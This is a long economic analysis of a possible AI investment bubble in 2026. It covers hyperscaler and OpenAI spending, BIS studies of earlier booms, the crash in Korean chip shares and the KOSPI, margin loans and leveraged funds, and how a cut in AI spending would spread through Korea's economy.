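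Annualized revenue is usually one month's or one quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Yang (2026) reports in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. "Stagnating" accurately describes the last two months but not the year as a whole.

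OpenAI's losses are harder to explain away. Its adjusted operating loss was 109% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 150% in the second. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. But it has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (Park Jeong-min, 2026). Over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue.

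OpenAI's problem may be its rivals more than a lack of demand for AI. Early testers disliked parts of its latest model, GPT-6.2, and Google's newest model has been gaining users. Anthropic, which has higher revenue than OpenAI and much smaller losses, raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever, and its shares were trading 45% above the offer price a month later. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still needs data centres full of memory. The report would be worse news for Korea if customers were cutting their AI budgets altogether, but Park says only that individuals and companies didn't increase their spending on OpenAI as much as it had hoped.

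Still, Korea could suffer even if only OpenAI got into trouble. OpenAI has committed to spend $750 billion with other companies, which are buying chips to fulfil its orders. If OpenAI had to renegotiate, these suppliers would need to find other customers for the capacity or stop building it.

### Is it bigger than the dot-com boom?

Published comparisons with the internet boom of the late 1990s disagree, mostly because they include different kinds of spending. Aldasoro and colleagues counted data centres and the factories that make computer hardware, and got about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, half the increase in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Writing in Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed puts AI infrastructure spending of $1 trillion a year at 2-3% of GDP, and says IT investment rose from 3% to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000. The analyst Joshi, in a report summarized in GMT8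 Press' *Learning From History*, counts all technology investment and puts it at 7.2% of GDP now, compared with 6.4% around the internet bubble. Joshi adds that technology's share has been rising for decades, which makes a new record less alarming.

It seems fairest to compare increases, since companies were already buying computers before either boom began. By Ahamed's figures, IT investment rose by almost 2 percentage points of GDP in the 1990s. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard shows that AI investment has risen by about 1.1 points so far, in less time. The AI boom is still smaller by that measure, though it may not be for long if hyperscalers invest a trillion dollars in 2027.

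### What happened after earlier booms

The BIS has published two studies of how investment booms end, and people quoting "the BIS study" may mean either.

In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues examined six booms: mining in Australia, commercial property in Japan, oil in Canada, oil in the United States twice, and American technology from 1994 to 2000. They took GDP growth in the year after each boom and subtracted average growth during it. On average, growth was more than 1 percentage point lower. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, although it was one of the smaller booms relative to GDP. They also found little sign that booms raise growth over the following five years, even when new technology drives them. (The series in which the study appeared had Shin Hyun-song as its editor, before he became governor of the Bank of Korea.)

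This simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of a boom ending from those of whatever else happened that year, and only one of the six was a technology boom. In January the three economists judged the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate".

The BIS annual report in June was gloomier. It compared AI with four technology booms: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification and other new industries in the 1920s, and the dot-com years. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its profits could justify. Investment then fell, and a recession followed. Wallstreetcn's coverage generalized this into a rule that every innovation behind a major investment boom had led to an economic contraction.

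Four cases can't support such a rule, especially since the BIS chose booms already famous for ending badly. The sample leaves out cloud computing, which attracted enormous investment in the 2010s without a comparable crash. The chart comparing the booms also uses inconsistent measures. It shows all British investment for the railways and all US private fixed investment for the 1920s, but only the hyperscalers' spending for AI. Spending by a few fast-growing companies will nearly always grow faster than investment in a whole country.

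The recessions also differed a great deal. After the dot-com boom, US output came close to shrinking for two quarters in a row but never did, and its fall was small compared with 2008, according to S&P Global (2025). Technology investment fell much further than GDP, by 18.6% over two years, according to Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*. It fell by 5% after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969. For a country that sells memory chips, the fall in investment matters more than the fall in GDP.

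### Why companies might knowingly overbuild

A separate BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models hyperscalers as competitors for a market that a few winners will dominate. If four companies compete for a $100 billion prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, then in the standard solution each spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. If all four spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance of winning the same prize, but a company that cut back alone would be less likely to win.

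In the fuller BIS model, investment also produces something useful and companies can borrow. Using figures from company accounts and announced deals, the model puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, and up to three times if demand responds weakly to price. This overinvestment isn't quite the same as a bubble, because the spending can be wasteful for society and still rational for shareholders. In the example, each company pays $18.75 billion for a one-in-four chance of $100 billion, which is worth $25 billion on average. The spending becomes a bubble if the prize turns out to be much smaller than the companies think. Because they have all bet on the same prize, they would probably discover this at about the same time.

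### The case that it isn't a bubble

Many of the companies that failed after 2000 had never made a profit, but Amazon's cloud business earned $17.8 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $46 billion, and Google's earned $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion. Use is growing even faster than revenue. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the amount of text processed rose almost seventeenfold in a year, and spending by the 500 largest customers rose nearly sevenfold. Microsoft has signed contracts for $677 billion of business it hasn't yet delivered, 73% more than a year ago.

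There is also little sign of idle capacity. Microsoft cut its investment plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering data centre capacity late. In 2002, by contrast, phone companies were using less than 3% of the fibre-optic lines they had laid. It is hard to argue that there is already too much computing power while customers are waiting for it. There could be too much in 2028, though. The BIS annual report warns that shortages can cause overinvestment, as companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

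Models are also improving quickly, and each improvement gives customers something new to pay for. Meta expects its Muse models to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, which would make many loss-making services profitable. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt forecasts based on canals and railways, since railways didn't become cheaper to run nearly that quickly. But competition may force AI companies to pass the savings on to customers. Amazon released a free-to-download model in the first week of December, and companies that can switch to such a model have less reason to pay OpenAI. A July BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy* (2026), still describes the productivity gain as potentially large but uncertain and uneven.

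The heads of the companies concerned express no doubts in public. Andy Jassy of Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and said of the cost, "We can fund this plan." SoftBank's Masayoshi Son denied in a June speech that AI is a bubble, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, but by October SoftBank's lenders wanted 9.75% interest.

### Cheap chip shares

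Share prices in a bubble are usually many times company profits, but Korean chip shares are priced low relative to profits. SK hynix closed at 1.25 million won on 4 December, which values its roughly 700 million shares at about 875 trillion won. That is only 2.6 times its annualized third-quarter operating profit. If profits stayed at that level, the company would earn its whole market value in under four years, even after tax.

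But we would expect a low multiple at the top of a chip cycle, because the multiple divides today's price by today's profit, and memory profits are highest just before they fall. If chip prices halved, as in the earlier example, SK hynix's operating profit would drop by 63%, and the same share price would be 7 times profits instead of 2.6. In a bad slump, the company would make a loss and have no meaningful multiple. Experienced investors in cyclical industries therefore tend to worry when multiples are low and buy when they are high.

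We can infer from the low multiple that shareholders don't expect these profits to last. If they already assume a steep decline, a moderate one needn't lower the share price much. But the multiple is weak evidence of whether hyperscalers are overspending, because a chip maker can have a modest share price and still lose most of its orders.

### Kim Young-ik's warning and the 57% figure

Kim Young-ik, an adjunct professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, gave a similar warning four months before Rogoff. In a book on AI and debt, he compared the Great Depression, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. Each time, he argues, the innovation was real, optimism pushed prices too high, and borrowing pushed them higher still. Wallstreetcn reports that he expected a turning point around 2027 and advised investors to hold cash and short-term bonds.

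Kim relied partly on the ratio of the total value of Korean shares to GDP, which he put at 220% at the end of June, against an average of about 70% since 2000. But the chip makers sell most of their products abroad, and their operating profits alone are now worth more than a fifth of national income. If the chip makers account for half the stock market, a ratio of 220% values them at about five times those profits. Their shares look very expensive relative to GDP but very cheap relative to profits, and which impression is right depends on how long the profits last. Kim also said, according to Wallstreetcn, that growth in Korea's chip exports had peaked in June 2025, but those exports more than tripled in the year to November 2026.

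He also cited an unnamed report that 57% of American hyperscalers' investment goes on chips from SK hynix and Samsung. This is almost certainly wrong. If Google spends 35% of its infrastructure money on the data centres themselves and 57% on Korean memory, only 8% is left for all the processors and networking equipment inside them, including Nvidia's expensive GPUs. The figure also looks too high when applied to the four hyperscalers' third-quarter spending. It would mean they spent about $120 billion on Korean chips, roughly two thirds of everything the two Korean companies earned from memory worldwide, including memory for phones and laptops. The true share is surely large and has risen with memory prices, but 57% is not a reliable basis for estimating Korea's exposure.

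### How much is an undated forecast worth?

Unlike Rogoff's forecast, Kim's and Joshi's have deadlines. Joshi expected the investment surge to end "this year". If he meant 2026, less than four weeks remain, and hyperscalers have raised their investment plans since January. Kim's forecast can be proved wrong by the end of 2027 or soon after.

His certainty is also less useful to a government than it seems. Suppose the chance of a burst is 15% in any given year. The chance of a burst is then about 80% over ten years and 96% over twenty. Someone who believes this can truthfully say that a burst is almost certain and still think next year will most likely be fine. If the yearly chance were 40%, a burst would be equally "certain" but probably less than two years away. The two cases call for very different plans, but "it will burst at some point" describes both.

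There may also be no burst. Hyperscalers could hold their investment steady for several years while revenue catches up. S&P's forecast offers a rough test. If free cash flow recovers by 2029 and the companies are still investing on today's scale, AI will have paid for itself and Rogoff will have been wrong about this bubble. If it recovers only because they have stopped building, Korea will still have been hit by a cut in AI spending.

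Rogoff's advice to save some of the chip profits would be just as strong without his claim to certainty, though. People insure their houses against unlikely fires because the premium is small next to the loss. A 15% yearly chance of losing a large part of the country's chip profits would be reason enough for Korea to save, and the evidence on debt, cash flow and earlier booms makes a risk of about that size plausible. How much to save is harder to decide, because Korea has to give up other uses of the money, and it gives up more with each year that the crash doesn't come.

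## Did the share price crash of 2026 already amount to the burst?

When Rogoff told his audience in Seoul that the AI bubble would burst, the KOSPI was already 41% below its June record. Two weeks earlier, Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist who blogs about recessions, had written that Asia's AI bubble had burst. Rogoff may therefore have been forecasting something that had partly happened.

### The rise and the June peak

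The KOSPI rose 76% in 2025 and then more than doubled by June 2026, according to Caixin. When President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025, he promised to lift the index to 5,000. *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) notes that it reached that level within a year. The index first rose above 8,000 on 26 May and above 9,000 on 18 June, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI tops another historic milestone 9,000 on chip rally* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix accounted for most of the rise, while much of the rest of the market was weak.

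Share prices swung sharply even before the peak. The index fell 8.29% on 8 June and rose more than 8% the next day. The VKOSPI, which measures how much volatility investors expect, rose from about 29 at the end of 2025 to almost 98 in late June, while share prices were still close to their record.

Newspapers have printed two figures for the peak, 9,385 and about 9,115. The higher one is the highest level reached during trading on 19 June, when the index closed at 9,052.42 (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *KOSPI slips from record high amid US-Iran uncertainty*). The lower one is the record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June (Im Eun-jin, 2026, *코스피, 또 사상 최고치…9,114.55 마감*). The often-quoted July low of 5,262.77 also seems to have been reached during trading, since the closing figures for 30 July imply a close of about 5,663 on the 29th. The table uses only closing levels.

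| Date (2026) | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Below the record close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,114.55 | +0.69% | – |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | −10.84% | 34% |
| 15 October | 5,554.22 | −7.57% | 39% |
| 6 November | about 5,060 | about −6% | 44% |
| 12 November | 5,342.73 | −0.61% | 41% |
| 25 November | 4,697.51 | −6.16% | 48% |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | +3.17% | 39% |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −5.01% | 42% |

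At its low on 25 November, the KOSPI was back at its mid-January level. The crash had erased nearly all of the index's 2026 gains but none of its 2025 gains.

### What set off each fall

The fall of 28 July came a day after the Chinese memory maker CXMT first sold its shares in Shanghai. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that analysts blamed fear of Chinese competition, high chip valuations and tension in the Middle East. American chip shares had fallen only 2.23% overnight, yet SK hynix lost almost 15% and Samsung more than 13%.

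The KOSPI climbed back to about 7,000 by early October and then fell for seven sessions in a row. The worst session, on 15 October, followed news of unexpectedly high US inflation, which pushed the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds above 5.3%. Lee Yeon-woo (2026) explained in *Black Thursday* that investors worried about companies that build AI data centres with borrowed money. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, had dropped 15% overnight, and Oracle's had dropped almost 9%.

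The KOSPI fell 5.28% on 5 November because investors thought the Democrats, who had just won the US midterm elections, might regulate AI data centres more tightly. That night the main index of US chip shares lost 12.25% amid concern about delays in building data centres, according to *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (Choi, 2026). On the morning of 6 November the KOSPI fell below 5,000, and the exchange halted trading three minutes after it opened. The index still closed above 5,000 that day, judging from the following Monday's figures in *KOSPI barely holds 5000, fails to regain momentum* (Park Han-sol, 2026).

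The day of Rogoff's lecture was calm by comparison. *코스피, 약보합 마감 '5400선' 탈환 실패⋯기관 '팔자'* (Seong Jin-woo, 2026) reports that institutions took profits after a two-day rebound. CoreWeave had published strong results, but investors were unsure who would continue to run Nvidia. That uncertainty grew over the next few days, and the US government introduced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that the index closed below 5,000 on 17 November for the first time since 2 February. It reached its lowest close on 25 November, after US technology shares fell. *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (The Korea Herald, 2026) connects that fall with worries about new tariffs.

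Six days of gains then took the index to 5,518 on 3 December. An analyst quoted in *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) said shares rose because investors expected the government to activate a fund that supports share prices, and because many thought shares had fallen too far. The KOSPI lost 5% the next day on the news about OpenAI's revenue. An analyst told Yonhap that investors feared slow growth at OpenAI would reduce spending on data centres.

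Taking all these explanations literally would be unwise, because reporters have to account for each day's move with that day's news. The KOSPI rose more than 6% on 24 November and fell more than 6% on the 25th, but the outlook for AI is unlikely to have changed that much from one day to the next.

### Why Korean shares fell further than others

On 20 November the KOSPI was 46.6% below its peak for the year. The main Taiwanese and Japanese indices were both down 27.7%, and the US Nasdaq was down 18.1%, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026), in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*.

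Part of the explanation is the weight of Samsung and SK hynix, which together made up a little over 53% of the index in August. On 28 July the two fell by about 14% on average, enough to lower the KOSPI by about 7.4%. The index fell 10.84%, so the two companies accounted for about two-thirds of that day's fall, and all the others together must have lost about 7%. Taiwan's index also depends heavily on one chip maker, TSMC, but fell much less over the year.

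Foreign investors had sold a net 200 trillion won of Korean shares in 2026 by mid-October, according to David Chung of the investment adviser Redpoint Partners, whom Lee Yeon-woo (2026) interviewed for *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem*. But they had also been selling while prices rose. A global fund that wants to keep 5% of its money in Korea might start with 100, of which 5 is in Korean shares. If those shares double, the fund has 105, of which 10 is in Korea, and it must sell 4.75 to get back to 5%. We can learn very little from such sales about what foreigners think of AI.

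Chung argues that the important change was in who could buy. In October, the National Pension Service had little room left to buy, because it hadn't sold enough near the peak. Samsung finished a 15 trillion won share buyback on 6 October, just as the seven-session slide began, and SK hynix had nearly finished a larger one. Individual investors were still recovering from July. On 13 October, foreigners sold a net 4.54 trillion won of shares, and pension funds and similar institutions bought a net 0.05 trillion.

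Short sellers couldn't help much either. They must eventually buy back the shares they borrow and sell, and their buying had contributed to the rebound in August, but by October they had few positions left to close.

### How a margin loan forces a sale

Many Koreans had bought their shares on credit. AsiaOne's *From euphoria to despair, Korea reckons with stock mania's emotional toll* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that loans for buying KOSPI shares reached a record 29.8 trillion won on 24 June, about 75% more than at the start of the year. One 34-year-old investor told Reuters that leverage was "the only way to climb the broken ladder".

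Suppose an investor has 4 million won, borrows 6 million from a broker and buys shares worth 10 million. Under a common rule in Korea, the broker requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan, which is 8.4 million. After a 20% fall, they are worth 8 million. Unless the investor adds cash, the broker sells 1 million won of shares and uses the money to repay part of the loan. That leaves 7 million in shares against a loan of 5 million, which is exactly 1.4 times.

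If the price then falls another 10%, the remaining shares are worth 6.3 million. This time the broker has to sell shares worth 1.75 million, although the second fall was half as large as the first. The investor has 1.3 million left of the original 4 million. Even if the share price returned to its starting point, the investor would have only about 3.1 million, because the broker sold more than a third of the shares on the way down.

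Some credit is much shorter-term. Buyers can pay 30-40% of the price upfront and the rest two trading days later, as Jun (2026) explains in *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level*. If they don't pay, the broker sells the shares at the next morning's opening auction. On 5 June, brokers sold 166.2 billion won of shares this way, the most in nearly three years.

But 166.2 billion won of forced sales is little compared with normal trading. On 25 November, when trading was moderate, investors traded 14.5 trillion won of KOSPI shares, almost 90 times as much. The official count of forced sales probably leaves out longer loans, since Jun reports the 166.2 billion as 9.1% of outstanding loans, which implies a total of about 1.8 trillion won, while all margin loans had reached 38 trillion. In mid-October forced sales rose to only 59.3 billion won, according to Edaily's *코스피 급락, 피눈물"…개미들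 반대매매 무려 '593억원'* (2026). Forced sales probably made prices fall further on some mornings, but foreigners sold a net 5 trillion won on 28 July alone, which must have mattered far more.

### Funds that double the daily move

On 27 May, less than four weeks before the record close, Korea's exchange began trading funds that return twice the daily change in the price of Samsung or SK hynix shares. The president's policy chief had asked why Korea should forbid what Nasdaq allows. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service later told lawmakers that regulators had hurried their reviews to keep to a policy timetable, according to *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered* (Jun, 2026).

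A fund of this kind with 100 million won of investors' money holds shares and derivatives that behave like 200 million won of shares. If the share price falls 10%, the fund loses 20 million and has 80 million left. It should now have 160 million won of exposure but has 180 million, so it must sell 20 million before the next day. After a 10% rise, it has to buy 20 million. Such funds always trade in the direction the price has already moved. In most markets, this trading would affect one company, but in Korea it affects half the index.

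They also lose money when a share falls and then returns to its starting price. If a share falls 10% and then fully recovers, the fund falls 20%, gains 22.2% and finishes 2.2% lower. After ten such falls and recoveries, it has lost about a fifth of its value. In July, Bae Jae-kyu, the head of Korea Investment Management, advised people to "pull out of" these products, an unusual warning from a fund manager (Park Han-sol, 2026, *Asset manager's rare warning reaffirms risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*).

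At the end of July, regulators raised the minimum deposit for buying the funds from 10 million to 30 million won. Shares still crashed again in October and November. The funds made the swings larger but can't explain why investors wanted to sell.

### Who lost money

Kim Jin-wook, Citi's chief economist for Korea, estimated in November that households could lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of 2026, or nearly 11 million won (about $8,000) per resident. He based the estimate on KOSPI and Nasdaq returns, not on data from people's accounts. The half-year began soon after the peak, so much of the loss was profit people had made only weeks or months before. Kim expected households to cut consumption by 8.4 trillion won, or 1.5 won for every 100 won lost.

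People who had bought late and on credit did much worse. An analyst at Shinhan Securities estimated in June that much of the recent margin lending had been used to buy shares when the KOSPI was between 8,200 and 8,400. The index fell about 43% from that range to its November low. In the example above, a fall of that size would reduce 10 million won of shares to less than 5.7 million, too little to repay the original loan of 6 million.

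The most precise figures cover the single-stock funds, including those that bet on a fall. Individual customers of ten brokers lost 6.31 trillion won on these funds between 27 May and 14 August, according to regulatory data in ifeng's *韩国散户投资杠杆ETF，损失6.3万亿韩元* (2026). Of that, they had realised 2.32 trillion by selling, and the other 3.99 trillion was still a paper loss. *단일종목 레버리지 개인 손실액 6.3조원 넘었다* (Hong Yeon-ju, 2026) puts the number of investors at 540,000, so the average loss was close to 12 million won. The data end in mid-August, before both autumn crashes.

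Investors in their forties and fifties bore 62% of the losses, so the crash did not mainly hurt the young. Investors aged 70 and over lost the most per account, about 30 million won. Rogoff said that older people hold much of the wealth, and they can lose some of it in a crash like this.

### Had the bubble burst?

In *Asian AI bubble bursts*, Roberts (2026) considered more than share prices. He argued that CXMT's cheaper memory would end the Korean chip makers' extraordinary profits, and that too much capital had gone into AI hardware across East Asia. China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had also fallen 40% since July. Roberts left open whether the trouble would spread to the United States.

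On share prices, Roberts has a strong case. By late November 2026 the KOSPI had fallen 48%, compared with a median fall of 43.7% in seven earlier crises, including those of 1997 and 2008, according to Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities. Korean shares may already have had little bubble left by mid-October, when Morgan Stanley put them at 1.05 times forecast book value (roughly, what companies own minus what they owe), close to the historical average. That measure isn't perfect, since a year of record profits has raised book value.

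His argument about profits has less support so far. Samsung and SK hynix both reported record profits for the third quarter, and Korea's exports reached a record in November. The contract price of DRAM was also higher that month than in July, whereas it should have been falling if CXMT had already ended the shortage.

But record exports are weaker evidence than they seem, because customers ordered many of those chips months earlier, while investors buy shares for future profits. In 2018, SK hynix's share price peaked in May, but its operating profit kept rising to a record in the third quarter, before memory prices collapsed.

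The same objection applies to Korea's financial authorities. At an emergency meeting on 15 October, they called the selling excessive and said that key industries were earning well and the economy's fundamentals were robust. They were right about earnings, but current earnings don't show what chips will sell for in 2028. On 4 December, the KOSPI was still almost 6% lower than on the day they met.

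No AI spending cut had happened by early December. Hyperscalers had raised their investment plans over the year, and Nvidia gave an upbeat revenue forecast in mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks erase early gains late Wednesday morning on retail selling* (2026). Reporters blamed the crashes on a new competitor, higher interest rates, an election, leadership trouble at Nvidia and disappointing revenue at one AI company, but never on a hyperscaler cancelling its chip orders. The construction delays come closest to a cut, since a half-built data centre doesn't need its memory chips yet, but the customer still intends to buy them.

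Share prices therefore fell severely in 2026, much more in Korea than in the United States, but without a cut in AI spending. Rogoff evidently didn't regard this as the burst, because on 12 November he still spoke of the burst as a future event and thought that prices might triple first. Roberts could fairly say that Korean shareholders had already been through a burst.

The fall could still lead to cuts in data centre spending, though probably not through Korean share prices, because American companies don't set their budgets by the price of Samsung shares. A fall in US shares is more dangerous because companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle rely on lenders, who tend to become cautious when a borrower's shares drop. Anna Wu of the Australian firm Floodlines Research told Lee Yeon-woo in November, "The signal to watch is not in Seoul," and suggested watching whether US chip shares stop falling.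 The hyperscalers' budgets would be a more direct signal, and they usually update those with their annual results, from late January.

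## How would a cut in AI spending spread through Korea's economy, and how large would the damage be?

If several hyperscalers announced lower 2027 budgets in late January, traders would react within minutes, but Korean chip plants would keep running and most Korean households wouldn't notice anything for months. In the most pessimistic of its recent scenarios, the Bank of Korea estimated that growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.9 points lower in 2028. That sounds mild next to Rogoff's "very painful", largely because the bank was estimating lost output, and Korea would at first lose mostly income.

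Most forecasters don't expect an outright cut in AI spending. The research firm Gartner expects growth in AI infrastructure spending to slow from 61% in 2026 to 19% by 2028, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). But if chip makers have built plants for faster growth, they could have too much capacity even while their customers spend more every year.

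### The first weeks

Share prices and the won would fall first. Foreigners who sell Korean shares usually change the proceeds into dollars, which pushes the won down. These flows can affect the won more than trade does. In July the economist Zhao Wei noted in Caixin that the won was still weak despite Korea's enormous trade surplus.

Memory prices would then fall. Small buyers pay spot prices, which change daily, while large buyers negotiate contract prices every month or quarter. Lower prices would therefore apply to most of Samsung's and SK hynix's sales within a few months, or later where long-term agreements set a minimum price.

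Korea publishes export figures for the first 20 days of every month, so a cut in AI spending would be noticed quickly. Yicai calls these figures an early warning for AI investment. Chip exports in the first 20 days of October were $27.5 billion, 222.5% more than a year earlier. The Lunar New Year holiday will distort the figures for February 2027, so the first clear evidence of a cut in January might come in March.

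### From lower prices to lower output

A chip plant costs nearly as much idle as running, so makers keep producing when prices fall and store what they can't sell. The stored chips count toward GDP. In the last slump, Samsung didn't announce a production cut until April 2023. The Bank of Korea dates the current upswing from March 2023, according to The Financial News' *How long will the semiconductor boom last?* (2026), so Samsung announced the cut at about the time the market hit bottom. A fall in output could easily come two or three quarters after the fall in profits.

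A fall in chip output would now reduce GDP growth more than it used to. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state-funded think tank, estimates that each percentage point of growth in the computer, electronics and optical industry, which includes chips, now changes GDP growth by 0.2-0.3 points. Kim Hyun-dong (2026) reports in *KDI "내년 3.9% 성장, 3분의 2는 반도체"…긴축 유지·항구적 지출 신중 주문* that KDI considers volume a bigger risk to 2027 growth than price, because the industry's weight in that year's figure is nearly settled. A price collapse in 2027 would lower the industry's weight for 2028, so a chip slump that year would reduce measured growth by less.

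KDI expects growth of 3.9% in 2027 and attributes about two thirds of it to chips, including building and equipping chip plants. If chip output and that investment stopped growing, growth would be about 1.3%. If electronics output then fell by 10%, growth would be another 2-3 points lower by KDI's rule of thumb, and the economy would shrink by roughly 1%. KDI has not forecast anything that bad. One of its economists told reporters that growth could drop below 3.5% if the industry did poorly.

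### Plants, suppliers and building sites

Chip makers' investment can fall sharply while their sales are still rising. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory this year and 120 next year, so the makers add capacity for 20. If demand grows by only 5% the following year, to 126, they need to add capacity for only 6, and their orders for new plant fall by 70%.

A half-finished plant earns nothing, so chipmakers would probably finish the buildings under construction but delay ordering equipment for them and postpone the next site. Equipment orders would fall within two or three quarters, and construction would fall after a year or more.

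KDI (2026) expects equipment investment to grow 8.7% in 2026 and 8.1% in 2027, and construction investment to grow 2.5% in 2027 after no growth in 2026. Construction depends heavily on the chip industry because the housing market outside Seoul is in a slump. In August KDI raised its forecast for construction growth in 2027 from 1.1% to 2.7%, mainly because of the chip plants planned in Yongin and Cheongju (Kim Hyun-dong, 2026, *KDI, 올 성장률 3.2%로 대폭 상향…"반도체 초호황, 체감경기 못 미쳐"*). If chipmakers postponed those plants, builders in the two cities would have little other work.

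Much of the damage from cancelled equipment orders would fall on other countries. The most expensive machines in a chip plant come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Because GDP subtracts imports, cancelling a Dutch machine lowers Korean investment and imports by the same amount, with no direct effect on GDP. Korea's smaller suppliers are a weak part of its chip industry, which would also limit the losses at home. They would still be badly hit, since many sell mostly to Samsung and SK hynix.

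### Bonuses, jobs and shopping

Korean chip makers usually pay their big bonuses early in the year, based on the previous year's profits. So workers would still receive bonuses for the record year 2026 if the crash came in January 2027, and their bonuses would fall in early 2028.

KDI estimates that the chip boom will add 0.6 percentage points to household consumption growth in 2027. Consumption is less than half of GDP, so losing all of that would lower GDP growth by less than 0.3 percentage points. KDI expects consumption to grow by 1.6% in the first half of 2027 and by 3.1% in the second, as more of the chip income reaches households. A crash in the spring would mostly prevent an improvement that households hadn't yet experienced.

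Economists disagree about how much of the money will reach households. Nomura forecasts growth of 2.9% in 2027 and Barclays 3.4%, while the Bank of Korea forecasts 4.1%, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook as doubts linger*. The 1.2-point gap between Nomura and the central bank is larger than the 0.7 points that the central bank thinks three simultaneous shocks would take off growth that year.

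Few people would lose their jobs directly. When KDI raised its 2026 growth forecast by 0.7 percentage points in August, it also cut its forecast for new jobs from 170,000 to 110,000, because the growth was in an industry that hires few people. A KDI economist said most Koreans work for small companies or for themselves and wouldn't feel the growth shown in the statistics. Many of them also wouldn't feel it if that growth disappeared, except those in construction and in the towns around the plants.

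Share losses reduce household spending sooner than lower bonuses do, and some of that effect has already occurred. Citi estimates that households will cut their spending by 8.4 trillion won because of this year's losses, which is about 0.25% of annual GDP. KDI blames weak consumption in late 2026 partly on the fall in share prices, along with low real wage growth, high inflation and the end of a tax cut. A further crash would reduce spending more, but Korean shares have already fallen so far that the next loss would probably be smaller in won.

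### Housing loans

Banks would face little risk from Samsung and SK hynix, which have more cash than they need, but they are exposed to people who have borrowed because of the boom. In the last week of August, apartment prices rose 0.65% in Yeongtong, the district of Suwon where Samsung has its headquarters, compared with an average of 0.19% in the surrounding province. At Yeongtong's pace, prices would rise 40% over a full year.

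Housing-related loans across Korea grew by about 4 trillion won a month from January to August. The total increase was about 1% of GDP, too little to endanger the banking system by itself, and Korean rules limit how much people can borrow relative to their income. But an engineer who bought an apartment in Yeongtong at peak prices, counting on bonuses to repay the loan, could lose the bonus just as the apartment falls in value. Defaults would take a year or more to build up, since most people pay the mortgage before anything else. Suppliers that borrowed to expand for the new plants could have trouble repaying their loans sooner.

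### How much income is at stake

In an illustrative example with rounded figures, Korea's GDP is 100 and the chip industry contributes 20 of it. If Korea keeps 80% of the value of its chip sales and spends the rest on imported materials and services, the industry's sales are 25 and its imports are 5.

| | Chip sales | Imported inputs | Income left in Korea | Direct change in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
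| Before the cut | 25 | 5 | 20 | – |
| Prices fall 30% | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Volume falls 10% | 22.5 | 4.5 | 18 | −2 |
| Both | 15.75 | 4.5 | 11.25 | −2 |

When volume falls, Korea needs fewer imports, so foreign suppliers bear a fifth of the loss. Korea bears all of the loss when prices fall, because its factories still need the same materials. A 30% price fall costs the country 7.5% of its income but has no direct effect on real GDP.

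Indirect effects come later. Suppose the chip makers cut investment from 4 to 2. If half of the cancelled spending would have gone to imports, Korean output falls by 1. If households also spend 0.5 less on Korean goods, real GDP falls by 1.5 in total when only chip prices fall, and by 3.5 when chip volume falls too. Growth and jobs therefore depend heavily on whether the plants slow down, while prices matter more for profits and taxes.

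### What would soften the blow

Korea hasn't yet spent most of its chip income, which is probably its best protection. KDI expects the current account surplus, roughly Korea's foreign earnings minus its foreign spending, to be $516.2 billion in 2026 and $601.3 billion in 2027, compared with about $100 billion in a normal year. The Bank of Korea governor's forecast for chip profits implies a 2026 GDP of roughly $2.5 trillion, so that year's surplus would be about a fifth of GDP. If chip income fell by $100 billion, Korea could keep spending as before and let the surplus shrink by that amount.

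This protection will shrink as Koreans start spending the savings in 2027. It also helps the country as a whole more than it helps individual suppliers or households, because two companies and their shareholders hold most of the money.

The surplus has gone into foreign assets, which Koreans could sell in a crisis and which would be worth more in won if the currency fell. But a crash would also reduce the value of many of these assets. Nicole Gorton-Caratelli of Bloomberg Economics told Yicai that since 2024 foreign investors in the United States have increasingly bought shares and corporate bonds instead of government bonds. She argues that trade surpluses invested in American assets spread the risks of the AI boom around the world. Savings in AI shares would give little protection to Koreans who earn their living from AI chips, because a crash could hurt both.

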